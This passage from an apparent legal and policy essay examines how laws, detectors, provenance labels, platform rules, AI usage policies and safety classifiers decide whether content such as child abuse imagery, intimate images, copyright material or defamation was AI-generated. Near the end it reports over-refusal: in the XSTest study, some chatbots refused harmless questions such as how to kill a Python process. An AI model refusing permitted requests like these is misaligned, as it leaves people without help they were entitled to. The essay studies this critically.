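In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of running, moderating or maintaining an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The offence, which was not in force in late August, carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It would not apply to a company whose customers misuse its image generator against its wishes. Companies are more exposed to liability than in Germany. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Act makes a business liable for any crime that a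 senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. It also lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content, and these could impose duties on providers without proof of intent.

Under the German analysis, the law is hardest on developers who release models for anyone to download. A company that runs its own service can improve its filters whenever it learns of a new kind of misuse, and its liability depends on the safeguards in place at each request. For a downloadable model, liability depends on the safeguards in place at the download, after which the developer has no control. If somebody else then modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that person. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore advise providers to host their models. That makes sense for avoiding prosecution, but it would leave fewer models that independent researchers can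 inspect and that people can run without sending their pictures to a company.

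## Proving where an image came from

A production-based definition is usable only if someone can find out how the content was made. Investigators of child abuse imagery have mostly done this by recognising files that had already been examined. Image generators produce new files that nobody has examined, and it is increasingly hard to tell from a picture alone whether it records a real event.

### Hash matching

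A *hash* is a string of letters and numbers that software calculates from a file and can use to identify it. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, describes how Google uses hashes. A trained employee or contractor looks at a picture or video and classifies it as abuse material. Google then stores the hash, without the picture, in a database. When a user uploads a file, the software calculates its hash and looks for a match. Some hashes match only identical files. Mai and colleagues explain that *perceptual* hashes match pictures that look similar. Google's video tool can recognise part of a known video or a slightly modified version of it.

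US companies must report the abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025 the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies used it. Hash matching works well for old material that people keep recirculating. Images of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

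A match with a hash list links a file to a decision that somebody made about an earlier copy. Skala pointed out that a tag inside a file only simulates its origin. A hash list avoids that weakness by keeping the history outside the file, but it is only as reliable as the original decision. A match is strong evidence of a real victim if the analysts knew who the child was, but if they only thought the picture looked real, it shows only that it looked real to them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, adds AI-generated images to its main hash list if they can't be distinguished from photographs, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. This makes sense in Britain, where the law treats the two alike, but a match with the list doesn't show an American court that anyone abused a child to make the picture.

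A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match, so companies look for new material with classifiers, programs that predict from a file's content whether it is abuse material. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that customers of its detection product matched about 1.5 million files to known hashes in 2025, while its classifiers flagged another 3.8 million suspected files that still needed review. The classifiers predict what a picture shows, but not whether a real child was photographed.

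New photographs of a child who is being abused now don't have a hash on the list either. NCMEC uses hash matching so that its staff view fewer familiar files and can concentrate on new ones, to reach such children quickly. Generated images also look new, so they take up time meant for the most urgent cases.

Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a matched file. In *Johnson*, Google's software had reported files that no employee had opened. The D.C. Circuit noted that three federal appeals courts require a warrant to open an exact match, while two others do not, on the theory that someone at the company has already seen the same content. It knew of no court that had extended this theory to inexact matches, and it decided the case on other grounds. The theory would be even harder to apply to a file that only a classifier had flagged, because nobody at the company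 would have seen any version of it.

### How much AI-generated material is there?

NCMEC has published two totals for 2025 reports connected with generative AI. Its page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives more than 400,000, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The annual report and an earlier version of the page give 1.5 million. The larger total also counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon about possible abuse material in AI training data, none of which included information that could lead police to an offender or a victim.

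*Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) gives the IWF's total file count for 2025, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's count of still images for the first half of 2026. *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (CADE Project, 2026) gives a separate IWF figure, which comes from children who asked for help with images of themselves.

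| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (NCMEC) | 2025 | Reports with any connection to generative AI, including Amazon's |
| Over 400,000 (NCMEC) | 2025 | Reports with such a connection, without Amazon's 1.1 million |
| Over 182,000 (NCMEC) | 2025 | Reports of people possessing AI-generated abuse material, making it or trying to |
| Over 158,000 (NCMEC) | 2023 to 2025 | Images and videos that NCMEC staff categorised as AI-generated |
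| 8,029 (IWF) | 2025 | Realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse |
| 6,310 (Pandey) | January to June 2026 | AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of abuse material |
| 420 (CADE Project) | January to June 2026 | Reports from British children who believed a sexual image of them was faked, whether or not with AI |

These numbers can't be added together or used to rank the two organisations' findings. One report to NCMEC may contain many files, and another may describe a failed attempt to make a file. Most of NCMEC's reports come from companies and concern users worldwide. The IWF's analysts search for material themselves, respond to reports from the public, and apply British law.

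"AI-generated" is also a loose description of NCMEC's totals. Of the 182,000 reports about offenders, more than 145,000 concerned people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file. Many of those cases may have started with a record of real abuse. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and only about 7,000 concerned people who generated or possessed the finished material. In more than 200,000 further reports, NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved.

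Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that send the files marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, recommended separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material. These categories would make the totals more informative, but only if someone could tell which category a file belonged to.

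The trend in the IWF's figures is difficult to interpret for the same reason. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* reports a 14% increase in AI-generated material in 2025, although videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third. In six months of 2026, however, the IWF recorded 40% more images than in all of 2025. The fall in 2025 may have been real, or analysts may have stopped recognising some of the images. They record a file as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so the IWF acknowledges that the true totals may be higher.

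### What a wrong label costs

Even a fairly accurate detector can do a lot of damage. Suppose police have 1,000 files, of which 600 show real children and 400 are synthetic, and a detector is right 90% of the time on each kind. It labels 420 files synthetic, but 60 of those show real children. If officers set aside everything with that label, one in seven of the files they ignore will be a record of a child's abuse. The detector labels the other 580 files real, including 40 synthetic ones, so officers may also waste time looking for children who don't exist.

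How often a "synthetic" label is right depends heavily on the proportion of files that are synthetic. The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and found 4,586 of them, about 1%, to be AI-generated. With 990 real files and 10 synthetic ones, the same detector would label 108 files synthetic, and 99 of them would show real children. The label would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, although the detector would be as accurate as before. The true proportion of synthetic files is probably higher than 1%, but nobody knows by how much, so it is unclear how far to trust such a label.

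Missing a child who needs help is much worse than wasting an officer's time on a synthetic image, so police could set the detector to label a file synthetic only when it almost certainly is. They would miss fewer children but would have to check more synthetic files by hand, which is the work the detector was meant to reduce.

### How well people and detectors do

Even 90% accuracy may be optimistic. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants identified images correctly 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If investigators in the invented example were right 62% of the time on both real and synthetic files, they would label 476 of the 1,000 files synthetic, and 228 of those would show real children.

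The participants in that study were members of the public looking at ordinary pictures, including landscapes, so the result may underestimate how well analysts who examine abuse imagery every day would do. Those analysts used to recognise many generated images by an "overly polished look", but the IWF found in 2025 that this no longer worked, because many now resemble ordinary photographs. In some cases they can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never happened. Like hash matching, this depends on an earlier identification, so it can't help when the child is unidentified or never existed.

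The same review describes automated detectors as little better than people, mainly because they are still unreliable on files that have been through common kinds of processing. A detector's score on clean laboratory images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a file that people have been sharing for months. Detectors also tend to do worse on images from generators released after they were built. A court would need to know the error rate on files like the one in evidence, which is hard to measure because most researchers can't lawfully hold abuse images to test on.

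### Who has to prove the origin?

If the evidence can't settle where a picture came from, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the American clause on images whose production involved "the use of a minor", the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a real child took part. If police haven't identified the child, the jury may have to decide by looking at the picture. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not always need an expert, because juries were "still capable of distinguishing between real and virtual images". That assumption was reasonable in 2003, but the Microsoft result makes it doubtful today.

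This rule protects people from conviction for pictures that involved no child. But someone with genuine abuse imagery may be acquitted by raising doubt about its origin, a tactic sometimes called the "deepfake defence". The IWF says that use of this defence is still limited in cases about abuse imagery, but that experts expect it to grow.

For lifelike images, Congress has moved the burden of proof to the accused, who can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the picture. Section 2252A(c) of the federal code requires the accused to notify the court and the prosecution at least 14 days before trial and describe any planned expert evidence. This defence does not cover altered pictures of identifiable children.

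The Supreme Court had already doubted this approach in *Ashcroft*. The defence in the 1996 law was narrower and did not cover possession or fully virtual images. Justice Kennedy wrote that making a defendant prove his speech was lawful raised "serious constitutional difficulties", and that someone who had not produced a picture might be unable to show who the actors were, or even whether they existed. The Court did not decide whether a more complete defence would be acceptable, because the 1996 defence was inadequate. Congress filled both gaps in 2003, but the difficulty Kennedy described remains.

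A compromise would require the defendant only to produce some evidence that the image was synthetic, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it wasn't. A recipient without access to the model or prompts might at least point to the website where he found the picture.

The burden of proof also determines how useful a detector's result is. In the invented example, a file labelled synthetic has an 86% chance of being synthetic. A defendant who has to show only that the file is more likely than not synthetic, the usual standard for such a defence, could succeed with the label alone, although the label would be wrong in 60 of the 420 cases. A file labelled real has a 93% chance of showing a real child, which many jurors would not consider proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If only 1% of files were synthetic, a synthetic label would be nearly worthless as evidence for the defendant. An expert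 who tells a jury only that a detector is "90% accurate" therefore leaves out much of what the jury needs to know, including how common synthetic files are.

The third approach is to make the origin legally irrelevant, as England does for images that appear to be photographs. *Ashcroft* generally prevents American legislators from doing the same for images that aren't obscene. English prosecutors don't have to prove that a lifelike picture shows a real child, but the police still need to know whether there is a child to rescue. Changing the definition therefore makes convictions easier without reducing the number of files that someone has to sort.

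### Provenance labels and watermarks

Recording an image's origin when it is made is easier than working it out later. A *provenance label* is information attached to a file that records which camera or program made it and, in some systems, how people have edited it since. The best-known standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect changes to the record. A *watermark* is a signal in the image itself, often invisible, that a matching detector can recognise.

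A watermark can be useful evidence of which model produced an image. Mai and colleagues give the example of a watermarked image found on a seized device. If the model that produced it is also on the device, this helps distinguish someone who made the image from someone who downloaded it, which matters where creating an image is a separate offence. However, some watermarks identify only the model, which thousands of people may use.

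The absence of a watermark proves very little, because the image may be a photograph or may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Signed labels from cameras could provide positive evidence that a picture is a record, which would help a journalist or someone documenting a war crime. They would help less with abuse imagery, since an abuser has no reason to authenticate evidence of his own crime, and the many existing photographs lack them.

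Even a genuine AI label doesn't establish that no child was harmed. It shows that a program generated or altered the picture, but the program may have started from a photograph of abuse. NCMEC's 145,000 reports about people using AI on existing abuse files suggest that this is common. A court that treated an AI label as proof that an image was fully synthetic would confuse whether AI was used with whether AI made the whole image.

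### Laws that require labels

China, the EU and California now require companies to label some AI-generated content.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Since September 1, 2025 | AI services add visible labels to content that could mislead the public and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms check for them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since August 2, 2026. Generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks | Providers mark their systems' output. People and organisations that use AI professionally disclose deepfakes |
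| California's AI Transparency Act | Since August 2, 2026 for large AI providers, from January 1, 2027 for large platforms, and from January 1, 2028 for makers of new cameras and phones | Providers add hidden labels, offer visible ones and supply a free detection tool. Platforms show users provenance data. Device makers let users add it to what they record |

Generative AI has undermined several definitions based on how content was made, and legislators have responded in part with these laws, which define a new category of content by its machine origin. A company whose generator produces a photorealistic picture has to label it, but a painter who makes the same picture by hand doesn't.

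This definition is easier to apply than the older ones because the main duty falls on the provider, which knows that its own system is generating the image. Nobody has to reconstruct the image's history afterwards. The provider's mark also means that the two files in the original thought experiment would no longer be identical, since one would carry information about its origin. The law works less well for downloadable models, because the provider is not involved when somebody uses one. California partly addresses this by requiring a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the model's labelling.

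The boundary of the category is uncertain because ordinary photography now involves much AI. The EU exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A provider therefore has to decide whether, for example, removing a stranger from a holiday photograph is a substantial alteration. Under the EU's definition, a deepfake must also resemble real people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic, so anyone applying the definition needs to know both how the picture was made and how viewers would understand it.

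China's rules are unusual in specifying what platforms must do when they are unsure whether AI made a file. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform must label it AI-generated. If the metadata contains no such label but the uploader declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the only evidence is the platform's own detection, the label is "suspected". These labels reflect uncertainty better than a choice between real and synthetic. They work as notices to viewers, but a criminal court has to reach a verdict even when an image's origin is uncertain.

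None of these laws makes content unlawful merely because AI generated it. Their purpose is to inform people, and a label does not affect whether a picture is abusive, defamatory or copied. The laws will also have the least effect on the people who cause the most concern. Someone who makes abuse images on his own computer already risks prison, so a duty to label them will hardly change his behaviour.

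### Testing what a model was trained on

Some legal arguments depend on the model's history as well as the picture's. Pfefferkorn's argument about training data, for example, requires proof that a generator learned from photographs of abuse. A developer that still has its dataset can compare the files with a hash list. If the dataset is gone, an expert can try *membership inference*, a test of whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. Models usually reconstruct the pictures they trained on a little more accurately than similar pictures they didn't, so the expert checks whether the model's error on the picture in question is suspiciously low.

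A picture can have a low error even if the model never trained on it, because it is very simple or closely resembles others in the dataset. False positives are the main obstacle to using these tests in court. Suppose an expert tests a model on 100,000 known abuse images, using a method that gives a false positive for 1% of the pictures a model never trained on. A model that had trained on none of them would still produce about 1,000 positive results. If the expert found 3,000, this would suggest that the model had trained on some of the images, but it wouldn't show which ones.

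The tests work better on small add-ons because these tend to fit their few training pictures very closely. The IWF notes that add-ons sometimes retain captions or file names from their training images, so investigators may not need a statistical test. A jury can also evaluate such text more easily than a small difference in error rates.

Even a reliable positive result from membership inference would show only that the picture was in the training data. The prosecutor would still have to connect that picture to the image in the case, which Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest would be difficult. Photographers who sue for copyright infringement have the same difficulty, but they can ask the court to order the developer to disclose its training records, which would be much better evidence.

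## Platform rules and AI usage policies

Social networks and AI developers write their own definitions of harmful content. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so an American company can ban pictures that *Ashcroft* prevents Congress from banning. Companies have to apply their rules to an enormous number of files and conversations, usually without knowing where a file came from or why somebody wants it.

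### Meta's manipulated-media rule

In October 2022, President Biden put an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's clothes, above her chest, where she had told him to put it. Someone later looped the footage, using only real frames, so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted the edited video with a caption calling him a paedophile.

In February 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, upheld Meta's choice to leave up an altered video of President Biden. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only video made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. The Biden video was edited without AI, and the edit changed what he appeared to do rather than what he said. The Board also thought the edit was too obvious to mislead an average user, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's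 *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024).

The Board nevertheless called the rule "incoherent". Atlanta Black Star's *Meta’s Oversight Board Blasts Facebook Policy Allowing Altered Clip of Biden* (2024) quotes the Board's complaint that the rule "inappropriately focused on how content has been created" instead of on specific harms, such as harm to elections. The criticism seems right. A viewer who believes a looped clip is as badly misled as one who believes a deepfake, and a fake video of a politician pocketing cash could do more damage than a fake speech. But the rule usefully left alone the trims and jokes people make with ordinary editing software, which a rule based on effects has to protect some other way.

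The Oversight Board recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and label it instead. In April 2024, Reuters reported that Meta would put "Made with AI" labels on generated video, images and audio. It would put a more prominent label on altered media with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on a matter of importance", whether or not AI was used. The ordinary label depends on how the media was made, while the prominent one depends mainly on its likely effect and could go on a clip like the one of Biden if Meta thought it deceptive enough.

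Photographers soon complained that Meta was labeling real photographs with minor edits "Made with AI". In July, Meta changed the label to "AI info", which Laptop Mag's *Is that Instagram photo AI?* (2024) describes as more inclusive but vaguer about how AI was used. That month, according to Loyola University Chicago, Meta also shortened its text on manipulated media and moved it from the list of misinformation that Meta removes to the list of content that it labels.

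Meta still uses both labels, but it can apply the ordinary one only if somebody finds out how the file was made. The Oversight Board later wrote that a video gets that label only if the person posting it discloses the use of AI or someone escalates the case to Meta's content policy team, which happens infrequently. The Board considered this inadequate for the amount of AI-generated content that circulates during a crisis or conflict. People who post fakes to deceive others have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Some Board members also wanted Meta to demote posts with a high-risk label or stop recommending them.

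Other platforms have set different rules. EU DisinfoLab (2023) compared four platforms and found that only Facebook and TikTok mentioned AI directly in their disinformation policies. YouTube had just announced measures on "synthetic content". Since March 2024 it has required uploaders to disclose realistic material that they altered or generated, for example if it makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. This rule covers actions as well as words, whether or not AI was used. YouTube labels videos based on how they were made, but its separate rule on removal also considers harm. Under that rule, it removes doctored video that misleads viewers and may pose a serious risk of egregious harm.

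### The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Unlike a social network, an AI developer knows that the content is generated, because its own system makes it, and has the user's prompt. But it doesn't know what the user will do with the result, or whether a woman in an uploaded photograph agreed to its use.

The table compares three current policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is dated November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024.

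| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and other sexualisation of children (output-based) | CSAM, "including AI-generated CSAM", and sexualising minors even in fiction (output-based) | Content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation (output-based, with possible exceptions for purpose or public benefit) |
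| Intimate images | "non-consensual intimate content" (victim-based) | NCII, including AI-generated material (victim-based), and tools "designed to produce it" (intent-based) | Content that facilitates NCII (victim-based and effect-based) |
| Copyright | "attempts to infringe" intellectual property (intent-based) | Infringing or otherwise violating intellectual property rights (production-based, because the law is) | Content that violates intellectual property rights (production-based, for the same reason) |
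| Defamation | Named but not defined (victim-based, with whatever else the law requires) | Not named. The nearest clause covers "deceptive or misleading information" about a person (intent-based or effect-based) | Not named. The nearest clauses cover violating other people's rights and certain claims made "in order to deceive" (mostly intent-based) |

All three companies now define sexual content involving minors without requiring that a real child be involved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also cover writing, whereas the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions. A sexual story about an imaginary child is therefore illegal in the United States only if it is obscene. An older version of Anthropic's policy banned CSAM, without mentioning AI, and content that "exploits or abuses minors". A user could have argued that a child who doesn't exist can't be exploited,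 but the current wording rules out that argument.

Google's clause is the broadest, since a history of child protection law also "relates to" abuse. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A historian might therefore get an exception, but Google doesn't guarantee one.

For intimate images, all three policies depend on consent, which the company usually can't check. Anthropic and Google avoid much of this problem by also banning sexually explicit content in general, whether or not the person shown consented. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such general ban, so consent matters more under them. Google added an express reference to non-consensual intimate imagery when it rewrote its policy, but according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*,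 the update introduced no new policies.

OpenAI has a separate rule against using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A clearly labelled, non-sexual video of a politician dancing might satisfy that rule, but labelling an intimate fake would not make it allowed. OpenAI separates deception from sexual misuse of a likeness, as Sobel wanted legislators to do.

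OpenAI's and Anthropic's copyright clauses treat an innocent user differently. A novelist who unknowingly publishes a passage from someone else's book has not attempted to infringe, so she appears to comply with OpenAI's rule. She may break Anthropic's, which is not limited to attempts.

Usage policies also fit defamation by chatbot poorly, because they regulate what users do. Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and didn't try to defame anybody. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's description of how its models should behave, lists damaging inaccuracies about a person as an example of an "execution error" and puts requests for harmful help in a separate group. OpenAI would therefore treat the same false sentence as a prohibited use if a user asked for the lie, and as a mistake if the model invented it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its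 Model Spec*, reports that the current version sorts risks into manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI can apply this classification by origin because it has a record of the conversation.

### What OpenAI tells its models to assume

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec in October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the new version's five values is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as staying within strict safety limits and considering the predictable results of what a model does. This value therefore combines fixed categories with judgment based on effects. Mowshowitz found the two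 versions similar overall and the red lines unchanged. Those red lines include a commitment that nobody should use OpenAI's models to create CSAM.

The 2025 version has unusually detailed instructions for handling content whose history the model can't check. It distinguishes three levels:

- *Prohibited* content, which the model must never produce. The only example is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".
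- *Restricted* content, such as dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. The model may transform it if the user supplies it, for instance by translating or summarising it, but may not add to it.
- *Sensitive* content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may also produce where the context is appropriate, as in medicine, history or art.

OpenAI justifies the exception for transforming a user's own material by its limited effect. Translating a text gives someone who already has it little extra ability to do harm, and many other tools could translate it. The model may convert an alumni directory that a user uploads into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, but it must refuse to collect the home addresses of a company's employees. The two outputs could contain similar information, but the user supplied the directory, and the upload is visible in the conversation.

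The model can't determine how the user got the directory. OpenAI instructs it to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide what they upload, and concedes that the model often lacks the context to check. OpenAI relies on other measures, such as monitoring and reports of unauthorised content, to address misuse. Congress also adopted a presumption about the origin of material, for lifelike images of children, but OpenAI's presumption favours the user.

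Models should treat copyrighted text differently depending on whether the user or the model supplies it. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain, and the model declines but offers to analyse its themes. A user who wrote the song would get the same refusal, because the model has no evidence of who she is. If she pasted in the lyrics and asked for a French translation, the model should help, on the assumption that she has the right to use them. It should make the same assumption and help if someone else pasted in lyrics copied from her website.

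### Classifiers without history

Companies also use separate programs to enforce their rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, as well as human review. A safety classifier receives a prompt, an output or both, and assigns them to categories of harm. Its developer usually trains it on examples labelled by people or other models. It scores each new case, and the company sets the threshold for blocking the output.

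Skala argued that Colour is not a function of the bits. A classifier's score is a function of the bits, since the same input produces the same score. If two conversations have identical text and differ only in facts outside it, training cannot teach the classifier to separate them. The company has to leave those facts out of its definition, replace them with something visible in the text, or get them from another source.

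Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, receives a conversation and a list of categories. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a code for any category that the conversation violates. Its categories largely follow a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The consortium's benchmark, AILuminate, tests chatbots for twelve hazards, including child sexual exploitation, sexual content, defamation and intellectual property.

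Llama Guard 3 defines defamation as responses that are "verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". This definition keeps falsity and likely harm from American law but omits publication and fault. It also excludes companies, so the false claim about Wolf River Electric would not count unless it also referred to a person. The definition of child sexual exploitation includes responses that describe or encourage the sexual abuse of children, and does not require the child to be real. The intellectual property category covers any response that may violate someone's intellectual property rights, which gives the classifier very little guidance on what to look for. Llama Guard 3 has no separate category for non-consensual intimate images, which could fall under sex crimes, privacy or sexual content.

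The table gives a pair of identical outputs for each of the four categories.

| Category | Two identical outputs | What distinguishes them | A likely proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | A passage in a survivor's witness statement, and the same passage in a story written to arouse | The writer's experience and purpose | Sexual detail and signs of the character's age |
| Intimate images | A nude edit of a photograph, requested by the woman in it or by her former partner | Her consent | Nudity and a photograph of a real person |
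| Copyright | A poem that a user's model reproduces with the poet's permission, and the same poem without it | Permission | A match with a known text |
| Defamation | "He is a convicted fraudster", written the day before an appeal court clears him and the day after | Whether it is still true | A named person and an accusation of crime |

In the defamation example, suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 accusations of crime against named people, of which 900 are true and 100 are false, and nothing in the wording separates the two groups. A classifier set to block 80% of such accusations will block about 720 true ones and 80 false ones. If the company lowers the rate to 20%, the classifier will block about 180 true ones and 20 false ones. Nine of every ten blocked accusations are true in both cases, so adjusting the threshold changes how much the company suppresses without making the classifier any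 better at identifying false accusations.

Real classifiers can do somewhat better than this because they are often built on language models that have learned many facts. One might recognise a false claim that a famous politician went to prison, but it is much less likely to recognise the same false claim about a local builder. In its documentation for Llama Guard 3, Meta warns that defamation and intellectual property may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a lot.

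The same limitation affects safety tests. AILuminate uses a group of models to decide whether a chatbot's responses violate AILuminate's standards. A good defamation result is evidence that the chatbot seldom writes things those models recognise as defamatory, but weaker evidence that its claims about obscure people are true.

### Harmless content that companies refuse

Some mistaken refusals are avoidable because the innocent meaning is in the text. In XSTest, a 2023 test, Röttger and colleagues asked chatbots safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and some chatbots of the time refused. A better model can correct this error by reading the whole sentence. But it can't tell from the text that a survivor's statement is legitimate if the facts that make it so are outside the conversation.

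The 2025 Model Spec allowed the model to discuss sexual content involving minors in non-graphic educational contexts, including non-graphic accounts of personal harm, and instructed it to keep a factual tone. This would allow a teacher to prepare a lesson on consent, or an adult to write about having been abused. It would not clearly cover a survivor's statement to the police if the statement includes graphic details that investigators need. The ban on sexual content involving minors also applied to transformations of existing text, so read literally, it would stop the model from translating the survivor's statement, even though she wrote it herself.

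Fiction has a similar problem. In OpenAI's example, the model should refuse to write a story about a sexual relationship between a high-school student and a teacher, but may offer one without sexual detail that explores the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. Most novelists can still get help with the subject under this rule, though it excludes a small number of serious works that are more explicit. That tradeoff seems justified for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since anyone could exploit an exception for literature by claiming to be writing a novel.

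A picture also may not show why it was taken. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged them as possible abuse material, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

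In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, under its rule on nudity. After protests, it restored the picture because of its historical importance. The company could make that exception because the photograph's origin was well known. An unknown photographer who recorded a similar scene last week would have a harder time getting one.

### Harmful content that companies allow

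An output can also look harmless when what makes it wrong lies entirely in its context. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write, "Tom left the company in March, shortly after the audit." To people who know that money went missing, this could imply that Tom stole it, which might be false. Nothing in the sentence would lead a classifier to flag it. Someone might also generate an ordinary picture of a former girlfriend in a hotel lobby with another man and send it to her husband. OpenAI's rule on likeness would forbid this, but the picture contains no nudity or violence, and a classifier that can't recognize her face can't detect that it shows a real person.

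A copyright filter that compares outputs with a list of well-known books may catch text copied from a bestseller but miss a poem copied from a small magazine. Both authors have the same rights, but the company is less likely to notice the copied poem.

Companies can recover some of the missing facts. They can use a reasoning model to review a long conversation, in which a user may have explained what he plans to do with the hotel picture. If the model has web access, a search might show that a court overturned the fraudster's conviction. Neither method would reveal whether a private person consented to an image. That person can report the image, but usually only after finding out that it exists.

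A company's complaint process may depend on how an image was made. Google has a process for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered with its AI tools without their explicit consent. It excludes non-AI intimate images and directs people who want illegal content removed to a different process. This makes sense for punishing misuse of Google's tools, since Google can act against the user's account. But the person depicted may have to work out which company's software made the image before knowing where to complain. The Take It Down Act's removal rule avoids this problem because it applies to the platform that hosts the image, regardless of whose software produced it.

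Businesses that build products on a developer's model may know more than the developer does about how it is used. Anthropic tells them they are best placed to deal with the risks of their products, because they control the design, the users and the flow of content. A service for lawyers who represent abuse survivors could verify its customers and keep their case files, so it would have good evidence that a disturbing statement was testimony. But under the 2025 Model Spec, no such business could have switched off OpenAI's prohibition on sexual content involving minors, however good its evidence.
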